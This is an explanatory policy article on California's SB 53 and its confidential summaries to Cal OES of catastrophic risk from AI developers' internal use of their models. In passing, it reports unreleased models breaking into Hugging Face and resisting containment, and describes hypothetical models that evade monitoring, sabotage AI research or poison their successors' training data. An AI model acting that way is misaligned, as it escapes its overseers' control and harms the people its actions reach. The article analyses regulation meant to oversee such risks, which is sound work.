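# California's confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from AI companies' internal use of their models (SB 53)

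## What are the internal-use summaries, and why does the law ask for them?

California requires the largest AI developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their most powerful models inside the company. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

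The duty comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The company assesses what could go wrong as its own staff and systems use a model, summarizes that assessment, and submits the summary to Cal OES through a secure online portal. Cal OES must limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. Californians can normally request state documents under the Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts these summaries.

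No summary appears to have become public as of early December 2026. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which links to the portal, has none. Outsiders who write about the summaries are therefore describing what the law requires, without having read any.

SB 53 was a second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose something else. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill that followed the experts' report "much narrower". Companies must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and then do what they have said, but the act sets no safety standard that a model must meet. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace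 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the aim as producing evidence. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait, so the act has companies disclose what they know about the risks and gives the government some means of checking it.

### The statute's terms

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models built on a broad data set, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a model can pass the threshold well after its first training run.

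A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and only large frontier developers must send Cal OES the summaries. Although the summaries concern internal use, a company that raised billions from investors, trained a frontier model, used it only internally and sold almost nothing would not have to send them unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold.

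There seems to be no official list of the companies covered, and SB 53 has no registration mechanism that would produce one, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Anthropic clearly considers itself covered, since it published a compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI, Google and Meta very probably qualify too, since they all build very large models and have revenues far above the threshold. A vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*, lists the same companies and "a handful of others", though it is weak evidence by itself.

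"Catastrophic risk" has a technical meaning in the act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The word "use" is what brings a company's own work with its models within the definition. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

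- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition excludes some risks even where the harm would be large enough. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

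The single-incident rule matters for internal use because some of the possible harms could build up gradually. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists sabotage of a company's own AI research among the main harms to fear, and notes that its effects could compound over time and be hard to detect. Under SB 53, such gradual damage is a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably contribute to one large incident of a listed type.

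Under SB 53, to *deploy* a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outsider mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A model could therefore be used throughout a company and tested by outsiders without being legally deployed. The act does not define "internal use". Delaney and colleagues take the phrase to cover both unreleased models and released ones that run inside the company with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. That reading fits the text, which refers to internal use of a developer's "frontier models" without limiting the duty to unreleased ones.

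SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". The public can read how a company intends to assess its internal use, but the company has to report its findings only to Cal OES, though it is free to publish more.

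A *transparency report* covers a particular model. The company must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. In it, a large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from that model, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies may include all this in a system card, the longer technical document that many already publish at launch.

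*Critical safety incidents* go to Cal OES by a separate route, normally within 15 days of discovery. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted and that make the model work), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
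- a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only when harm has already occurred. That is a high bar, and an incident in July 2026 did not meet it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called that gap a mistake. The internal-use summaries do not require harm to have occurred, because they concern assessments of what might happen. It is less clear whether they would cover a case like this one, because the models were being tested at the time and the act does not define "internal use", which leaves open whether testing counts.

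### An emergency agency as the reader

Californians know Cal OES for wildfires, floods and earthquakes. It is part of the Governor's office, and its responsibilities cover "natural, technological, or manmade disasters", according to a California Legislature digest of existing law. Its ordinary work includes planning for catastrophes. By March 2026 it already had four such plans, including one for floods in Northern California, according to the Assembly Committee on Emergency Management's bill analysis, *AB 2472* (2026). The bill would have it write new ones for wildfires on the edge of towns, pandemics, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents.

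The last of these overlaps with the first kind of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Cal OES also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the reporting portal. The choice of agency therefore makes some sense if the summaries are meant as early warning of a disaster. It is harder to defend if they are technical evidence that somebody has to examine, because disaster agencies don't usually do that work.

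### The gap before release

The act's opening findings cover evidence, public trust and timely information for the government, but not internal use. Readers have to infer from how the rest of the act works why it requires these summaries.

The main public disclosure about a given model is the transparency report, which a company must publish when it deploys the model. Until the company makes the model available to outsiders, it can use the model internally as widely as it likes without having to publish a report on it. Delaney and colleagues write that companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release. They cite GPT-4, which OpenAI used and tested for roughly six months before its public launch in March 2023. If SB 53 had covered GPT-4, with summaries due every quarter, OpenAI could have told the state about risks from the model's internal use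 once or twice before it had to publish anything about the model.

The interval varies widely. Delaney and colleagues believe it has shortened since then, citing GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before launch, though OpenAI may well have used it in-house for longer. When the interval is this short, a system card may come out before the next quarterly summary is due, in which case the summary loses its advantage in timing. The summary can still describe how the company uses the model internally, which a report written for a launch need not do.

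Some models may never be released to the public. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally in February 2026 and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners access that April, but did not plan to make it generally available because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Delaney and colleagues also foresee a commercial reason for holding models back, which is that a model that greatly speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors cannot buy access to it.

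### Why internal use carries risks of its own

Kwon and Casper argue that companies accept risks in-house that they would not accept with the public, because they feel in control. The users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, and the company controls the machines the model runs on. This is one reason a model that no customer can reach might still concern the state.

The clearest case is the "helpful-only" model, a version built to comply with any request. Developers remove the customer version's refusals and filters to make the model more useful for research, and sometimes to measure the most harm it could do. An employee who means harm then has a stronger tool than any member of the public.

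Internal models also have more access to a company's systems than the chatbots outside users get, which cannot run code on the developer's servers. According to Kwon and Casper, a model that does research for the developer may be able to read the company's code, change experimental code and launch training runs. Delaney and colleagues write that it may also have access to model weights, security controls and the systems that test models for safety. If such a model misbehaves, or a malicious insider directs it, the damage could include theft of the weights, and the developer's safeguards would no longer apply to the stolen copy.

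Few outsiders can notice problems with a model that a company uses only internally. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Internal use produces none of this information, so officials learn only what the company decides to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before a drug goes on sale.

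Companies also use AI to build AI. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) or a compromised one could skew safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code, or poison the data used to train its successors. Faults in an internal model could therefore be passed on to models released to the public.

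Much of this is reasoning from access and incentives, and more recorded cases would strengthen it, but there is now some reported evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, says that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told Mills that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company's reply, as Mills reports it, disputes the account. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI pointed to new safety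 requirements that could slow its releases.

California's government has similar worries. On 18 November, Governor Newsom's office recommended mandatory safety standards, more transparency about automated AI research, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials consulted Cal OES in preparing the recommendations. The existing act does not give the state the power to impose such a cap.

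Mills also reports a debate, within both companies and elsewhere, about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If a company did that, it would never make the deployment that triggers a transparency report. Unless there was an incident serious enough to report, the quarterly summary would be the only document in which SB 53 requires the company to tell any government what risks it had found in using the model.

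## Why are the summaries confidential?

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use on their websites, with sensitive passages blacked out. Amendments on 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed the bill, replaced this requirement with a confidential summary to Cal OES. The Legislature's official reason is that the documents may contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold parts of the documents, but a much weaker reason to withhold them entirely.

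### The July bill

When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. No version before that summer contained anything about disclosing risks from internal use. Wiener added the disclosure rules on 8 July, three weeks after the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out. The report was written by experts Newsom had convened, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

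The new text required a large developer to post on its website "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, according to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This meant publishing the assessment itself, not a summary. The developer also had to state its reporting schedule, in days, in a published safety protocol (the forerunner of the frontier AI framework), so anyone could have known when an assessment was due and noticed if it was missing.

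On 16 July, with Wiener's agreement, the committee widened the duty to also cover assessments of "dangerous capabilities". A model had a dangerous capability if it could, for example, assist in a cyberattack, whether or not anyone expected mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A company that found an unreleased model was very good at hacking, but judged a catastrophe unlikely, would probably still have had to publish the assessment.

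Companies could redact whatever was necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they had to describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allowed, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Under the July bill, reports of critical safety incidents would have gone to the Attorney General, who would also have enforced the act. The committee's amendments exempted those reports from the Public Records Act, but the bill still made companies' risk assessments public. The committee also added a new type of reportable incident, which occurred when a model first reached a danger threshold set by its developer. This applied even before release, so the Attorney General would have heard about a model that crossed a threshold while only the company's staff were using it.

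Committee staff wrote that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and that publishing the internal-use assessments would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" understand and prepare for those risks.

### What changed in September

The 5 September amendments rewrote the provision, and the Legislature passed it in that form.

| | July text, with the committee's amendments | Text of 5 September |
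|---|---|---|
| Document | The assessment itself | A summary of it |
| Reader | Anyone, on the company's website | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Subject | Catastrophic risk and dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic risk |
| Schedule | Set by the company in a published protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company gives Cal OES in writing |
| Sensitive details | Blacked out, with a published explanation | No duty to say what the summary leaves out |
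| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To Cal OES |

The amendments changed both who reads the document and what it contains. A wish for secrecy explains the change of reader. It does less to explain why that reader gets only a summary, since an official allowed to see a confidential file would learn more from the whole assessment. A summary would do less damage if it were stolen, but its reader may not be able to tell that something is missing, as they could with a redacted page.

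The Assembly floor analysis lists the change last among thirteen amendments, describing it as the removal of these risk assessments "from public disclosure requirements". The committee's September analysis has much the same list and says the purpose was "to address opposition concerns". In their revised case for the provision, the committee's staff still wrote that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, but they no longer mentioned experts or the public. They also changed their July statement that the bill would give "insight" into models from training onwards to "some insight".

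The public record does not show who asked for this particular change. In CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told members that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also said the amendments resulted from negotiations with the Governor's administration and others. Wiener mentioned the move to confidential reports in his opening remarks, but no member asked him about it. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

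The secrecy mattered more because the bill also lost other provisions that could have helped outsiders learn about, or check, a company's account of its internal models. The July version would have required independent audits from 2030 and entitled auditors to see everything the company had produced to comply with the act. By September, the bill no longer required those audits, and companies no longer had to report when a model first crossed a danger threshold. The whistleblower protections also no longer covered contractors, and committee staff pointed out that this left outside testers and auditors unprotected.

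### What supporters and opponents wrote

Anthropic supported the amended bill. In the letter that the committee reproduced, it listed the main requirements and wrote that companies would "even confidentially disclose summaries" of their assessments of internal use. Anthropic presented this as a point in the bill's favour, but did not argue that confidentiality is better than publication. Its main argument was about competition. Without a law, it wrote, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, whereas SB 53 would hold them all to the same standard.

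Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Its examples from its own practice were its Responsible Scaling Policy (its published rules for managing risk as models improve) and its system cards. Both are public documents, and neither is a regular report on internal use, so the claim is less convincing for the confidential summaries than for some other provisions.

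Three business associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, found confidentiality insufficient and opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, they called the quarterly cadence "unnecessary", though in that passage they gave no reason and proposed no other interval. They also warned that Cal OES would have to take serious steps to keep the information from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors", and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirements could make people less safe. They would have preferred that companies not have to disclose trade secrets or cybersecurity information at all.

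The concern about theft is reasonable. Cal OES would hold files from several of the world's leading AI companies in one place, which would make it an attractive target, and rules on who may read the files do not by themselves keep hackers out. That risk justifies good security and leaving the most dangerous details out of the files, but it is a weak reason to keep the rest confidential, since hackers gain nothing by stealing information that is already public.

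Most of the companies that would have to file summaries took no part in the argument publicly. When a member asked Wiener at the hearing why the large platforms had not taken a position, he said he couldn't speak for them.

Critics of the finished law thought it too weak. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the act a first step but says it "lacks verification". It also quotes Newsom, whose administration had negotiated the late amendments, as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Neither criticism is specifically about the confidential summaries, but the one about verification applies especially to them. Outside experts never see the summaries, so they cannot compare them with what they know of a company's models, as they can with a public framework or transparency report.

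### The Legislature's official reason

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to the writings of public officials and agencies. A law that limits this right must come with findings that identify the interest it protects and show why that interest needs protection. In section 6 of SB 53, the legislature finds that incident reports, employees' reports and "assessments of risks from internal use" contain some information that could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident" if made public.

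The July draft had nearly the same sentence. It covered incident reports, auditors' summaries and employees' reports, but left out internal-use assessments because companies were going to publish those. In September the drafters added six words to include the assessments, but gave no separate reason. The part about compromising the response to an incident fits a report of an ongoing emergency better than a quarterly account of what might go wrong.

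Trade secrets seem to have been part of the reason for the change, although the finding does not mention them and the act justifies confidentiality only as a protection for the public. At the September hearing, a member worried that the bill might stifle innovation. Wiener, the bill's author, answered that "we built in protections", and gave two examples: companies could redact trade secrets from what they published, and could report confidentially to Cal OES on models they had not deployed. He thus presented confidential reporting partly as a protection for business.

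### Does the argument cover whole summaries?

In both July and September, the trade associations relied on the same passage of the *California Report*. The report says that general details about a model's risks can be made public without undermining security, especially if other models or technologies have already shown the same risks. It says that specific details about concrete vulnerabilities need more care, and that people who can fix them should be notified before the details are disclosed more broadly.

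In July the associations used this passage against the requirement that companies publicly describe their cybersecurity practices in detail. They compared that to a bank posting online its security camera plan, its guards' protocols and how often it empties the vault. That was a fair use of the passage. In September they quoted it again, against the quarterly summaries, and wrote that the working group "warns against this level of disclosure". But the summaries were to go confidentially to a state agency, and the passage is about what to tell the public, and when, so it does not support that objection.

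The report's reasoning also doesn't support keeping the whole document from the public. Suppose a company finds that a model it uses to write code sometimes tries to get around the software that monitors it. The company could publish the fact that this happens, which is a general detail, and developers have reported such behaviour before. It could withhold the exact method that works, which is a specific vulnerability, until it had fixed the problem.

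The passage is less helpful when the risk is new. If nobody knew that a model could do a certain dangerous thing, learning that one can might encourage others to try. A company would then have grounds to withhold even the general finding, at least for a while.

The July bill already let companies redact information to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets, which would have covered the concerns raised in September. SB 53 still lets companies redact dangerous details from their transparency reports, even when the reports discuss the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. If redaction is safe enough there, the Legislature needed some further reason to rule out publishing any part of a summary written about the same model a month earlier.

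One possible reason is that an assessment of internal use probably reveals more about a company's own security and monitoring, so more of it would be redacted. Redactions can also reveal information. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued in July that having to describe and justify them could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. Competitors might also learn a good deal just from knowing that an assessment of an unreleased model exists.

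Perhaps the best argument is that a company may tell a state agency more in private, though neither Anthropic nor the three associations raised this in the letters the committee quoted. Journalists, competitors and people who might sue the company could all read a published summary, and its lawyers would edit it with them in mind. A company that dreaded publication would also have had a reason to assess less, because the duty, in July as in the final act, applies to "any assessment" it makes. Confidentiality makes candour less risky, but the company still decides what goes into the summary, and no outsider can check whether it has been frank.

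The *California Report* as a whole leans towards more openness than the passage the associations chose. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which knew more about the harm their products did than they admitted, and recommended making developers' knowledge of risks accessible to "policymakers and external experts". It also argued that companies have stronger incentives to behave well when risk assessments are publicly disclosed and verified. The extracts on internal use that the committee chose call for oversight but do not specify whether it should be public. A confidential summary gives the state some oversight, but external experts do not see it.

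Legislators had options between full publication and full secrecy. For critical safety incidents, the act requires Cal OES to produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027, but it requires nothing similar for the internal-use summaries. With so few companies, readers could often guess which one an anonymised finding came from. Publishing the summaries after a delay might work better, because both the commercial and the security reasons for secrecy weaken once a company has released a model and fixed its known faults. But the exemption from the Public Records Act has no end date.

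## What must a company send, and when?

After the September amendments, the duty is one 58-word sentence, subdivision (d) of section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. It specifies the document, its subject and a default interval. The company decides nearly everything else, including the summary's contents and length.

### "A summary of any assessment"

The act doesn't list what the internal-use summary must contain, so anything from one page to fifty could comply. If the summary seems thin, the act gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment. The act is more specific about other documents. Every frontier developer's transparency report must contain seven items, including the languages the model supports, and a large developer's must contain four more. A critical safety incident report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident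 qualifies and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The word "any" could mean every assessment the company makes, or whatever assessments happen to exist. On either reading, a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, and subdivision (d) does not itself require it to make one. It is also unclear whether such a company must write to Cal OES to say so.

Another difficulty is that the definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. If a company studies its internal use and concludes that the risk is immaterial, its lawyers might argue that it did not assess *catastrophic risk* and so need not send a summary. If they were right, the state would receive summaries only of assessments that found a material risk.

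A company probably has to send a summary even if its assessment finds that the potential for catastrophic risk is low. The next section of the act, which tells Cal OES to set up a confidential channel, refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk". Cal OES uses the same words on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where it directs companies to submit their "periodic summaries". An assessment that finds low potential still fits that wording.

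The word "any" also makes this duty wider in one respect than the public reporting duty. In its transparency report, a large developer has to summarise only the assessments it conducted under its frontier AI framework, but subdivision (d) also covers assessments conducted outside it. For example, if a company's security team assessed a catastrophic risk from an employee misusing an internal model, the company would have to summarise that assessment for Cal OES even if it had not committed to that work in its framework.

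### Where the duty to assess comes from

The obligation to assess catastrophic risk from internal use comes from the company's own framework. Subdivision (a)(10) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The developer must then follow the framework. If it doesn't, the Attorney General, and no one else, can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Once the company has made the promised assessment, subdivision (d) requires it to send a summary.

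The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a privacy think tank, treats (a)(10) as a requirement to assess the risk from internal use. California State Assembly committee staff described the bill more loosely, as making developers explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, which seems to allow them not to assess those risks at all. The statute's wording favours the stricter reading, since a company that said it did not assess internal use would hardly be describing its approach to assessing it. But a company could still comply with a limited approach, such as promising one assessment a year or promising to examine only one kind of risk, and that would reduce the minimum it had to send Cal OES.

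Subdivision (a)(4) calls for a review before a company uses a model "extensively internally", which implies that some assessment should exist before the model spreads through the company. The act does not define "extensively", so a company could let a few research teams use a model for weeks and argue that extensive use had not begun.

A company can rewrite its framework to promise less. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see whether the company has weakened or strengthened its promises.

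A framework can be much more specific than the act requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical company, drawing mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI but also on SB 53. In the draft, the company runs light evaluations before it gives new teams access to a model, gives the model new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. Evaluations at these points would give a company something to summarise whenever its internal use changed in an important way. The draft also has a section for internal-use risk reports. METR warns that its example may not comply fully with the law.

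### What the companies have promised to assess

Google has published one of the more detailed accounts of internal use. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets a threshold for models that are aware enough of their surroundings, and good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. When a model reaches the threshold, Google will carry out "periodic" assessments of the risk that remains after safeguards, taking into account what it calls high-risk internal deployments. Those deployments may go ahead only after Google's appropriate governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

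OpenAI promises less in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. It applies the framework's processes to models that outsiders can use, but to internal models only "in some cases" and with regard to "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". That last phrase closely follows (a)(10), where the word "including" before it makes circumvention of oversight one example of a risk from internal use. OpenAI's version covers only that risk and does not specify which cases it means.

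On its face, that is narrower than the statute. An employee who used an internal model to help design a weapon would create a risk from internal use without the model circumventing anything. OpenAI does address insiders in its security chapter, where it writes that it screens staff and contractors, monitors for anomalous activity and runs models in restricted environments. It also keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the legal minimum. It may therefore assess much more than it has promised California. If so, its summaries would have to cover that work too, because the statute applies to "any assessment".

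Google's framework directly addresses misuse by insiders. When a model becomes capable of giving serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, Google requires additional safeguards against misuse for external deployment but not for internal deployment. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff. That may be right, since employees are fewer than customers and easier to trace, but the framework gives no evidence for this. A summary to Cal OES would be a natural place to provide it.

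xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which Elon Musk's AI company last updated two days before SB 53 took effect, had one sentence on how it assesses internal use. xAI wrote that it reviewed "catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". It also listed the share of its code that its models write among the figures it might publish. Neither passage survives in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which replaced that version on 30 June.

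(a)(10) requires a description of how a company handles internal use specifically, and a reader of xAI's June document has to piece one together. xAI now promises to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable, and says it may run extra evaluations if integrating a model into its own systems materially increases risk. The company could argue that this text still covers internal use by implication. xAI does not explain the deletion in that document.

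Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments separate. It announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and said the risks the framework covers include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and sabotage by AI, which is one of the main worries about internal use. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy or differ from it to separate documents.

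Meta has also updated its framework, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades AI companies. The institute judged that the frameworks of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had become fuller but had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists documents from Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, though a company can publish a framework without being covered by SB 53.

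*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already given low scores to twelve of the frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper acknowledged that low scores might be natural in a young field. Its criteria cover risk management in general, not internal use specifically, but it also found that many commitments are vague. This matters here because a company can keep a vague promise to assess risk by doing a very slight assessment.

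### Which use, and which risks?

Subdivision (d) covers released and unreleased models that a company's staff use in-house. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called them "internally-deployed models", a phrase that fits both.

The duty covers only a company's use of "its" frontier models. If one AI company's engineers use a rival's model to write the code for their next training run, their employer is not using its own model, and the rival is serving an ordinary customer. Neither company would have to assess the work as internal use. Each may still have to consider it under other provisions, but the state would not get a summary about it under this subdivision.

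Companies may also be able to leave work for the federal government out of the summaries, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a contract forbade a company to disclose how it used a model for a defence agency, for example, the company could omit that use. The act also lets companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead of California's for incident reporting, but this does not appear to excuse them from sending the summaries.

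The definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what the summaries must cover. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that it leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination, but these objections mostly concern AI in public use. For models used in-house, the most important omission is probably faster AI research.

Google's framework, for example, has a separate threshold for acceleration. A model reaches it when Google has used the model to make AI development substantially faster than its historical rate. Google tracks this because such capabilities, if poorly managed, could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. California officials would presumably want to know if a company had reached that point. But faster research is not an incident, and because it does not by itself involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, it is not a catastrophic risk under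 SB 53.

An assessment of acceleration would fall within the duty if it connected the faster pace with a qualifying event. For instance, a company might find that its safety testers could no longer keep up with new models, and that one of those models could foreseeably escape control and carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack. The summary would then have to cover at least that part of the work. If the company only measured the speed-up, it could reasonably keep the result to itself.

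So what the state receives may depend on how a company divides its assessments into reports. A company that studies sabotage, loss of control and acceleration in a single assessment would probably summarise all of it, while one that covers acceleration in a separate report might send nothing on the subject. The narrow definition usefully keeps an emergency agency's attention on emergencies, but it was not written with this kind of risk in mind.

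### Leaving things out, and getting them wrong

SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and dangerous details when it "publishes documents to comply with this section". A company sends its internal-use summary to Cal OES without publishing it, so the clause does not apply. The company therefore has no statutory permission to redact the summary, which might seem to favour the state.

In practice it may do the opposite. The clause keeps the July bill's duties to explain each redaction and preserve the original text, but those duties do not apply to a summary either. When writing the summary, a company can leave out anything it would rather not mention.

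The main legal check on the summaries' contents is that a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about whether it is following its framework. The ban covers what a company tells Cal OES in confidence, because it is not limited to public statements.

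Suppose a company's assessment found that a coding model had evaded its monitoring software three times in a month, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A summary stating that no model had evaded monitoring would be false. If it stated only that monitoring "remains effective", it would probably be misleading, though the company could argue about what "effective" meant. The hardest case to prove would be a summary that discussed weapons and cyberattacks accurately but left out monitoring. The Attorney General would have to show that the omission made the rest misleading, without a list of required contents to compare the summary against.

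The act excuses a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". A company that tested a model competently and reported a low risk would be protected if it turned out to be wrong, but one that sincerely believed its model was safe after barely checking might not be. This rule is sensible because AI evaluation is uncertain and even honest assessors will sometimes be mistaken. However, it does little to discourage companies from writing vaguely to limit the claims they may have to defend.

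A false summary would also be hard to detect from the summary alone. Employees who have seen the assessment behind it are best placed to notice. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act and report it to the Attorney General. This protection makes the ban on false statements easier to enforce than if it relied on Cal OES to spot a contradiction.

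### Quarterly, unless the company chooses otherwise

The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) says the summaries are due quarterly by default. A company can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies Cal OES, and does not need the agency's approval. The act sets no maximum interval and does not define an unreasonable schedule, so a court might have to settle a dispute over the interval. A company that put new models into internal use every month would have difficulty defending a yearly filing.

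The subdivision ends with the words "with written updates, as appropriate". Grammatically, they most naturally refer to the schedule, meaning that a company should tell Cal OES if its timetable changes. They could also mean that a company should update a summary that has gone out of date, which would be far more useful to the state.

No company's schedule for filing the summaries with Cal OES appears to be public. Neither OpenAI nor xAI mentions the summaries in its current framework. Google doesn't mention them in its section on disclosures either, though it aims to share information with governments when a model reaches one of Google's critical thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

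The companies do give intervals for related work, and these vary:

- xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year.
- OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, a process it describes in connection with European rules.
- Anthropic's voluntary policy calls for public risk reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, a news article on version 3.0 of the policy.
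- Google gives no interval for its "periodic" assessments.

Some summaries could contain little if a company files them more often than it assesses its internal use. For example, a company that assessed once a year and filed every quarter might have no new assessment to report in three of its four filings.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Even quarterly filings can miss the period when a company uses a model only internally. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, 42 days later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also puts the interval at six weeks or more.

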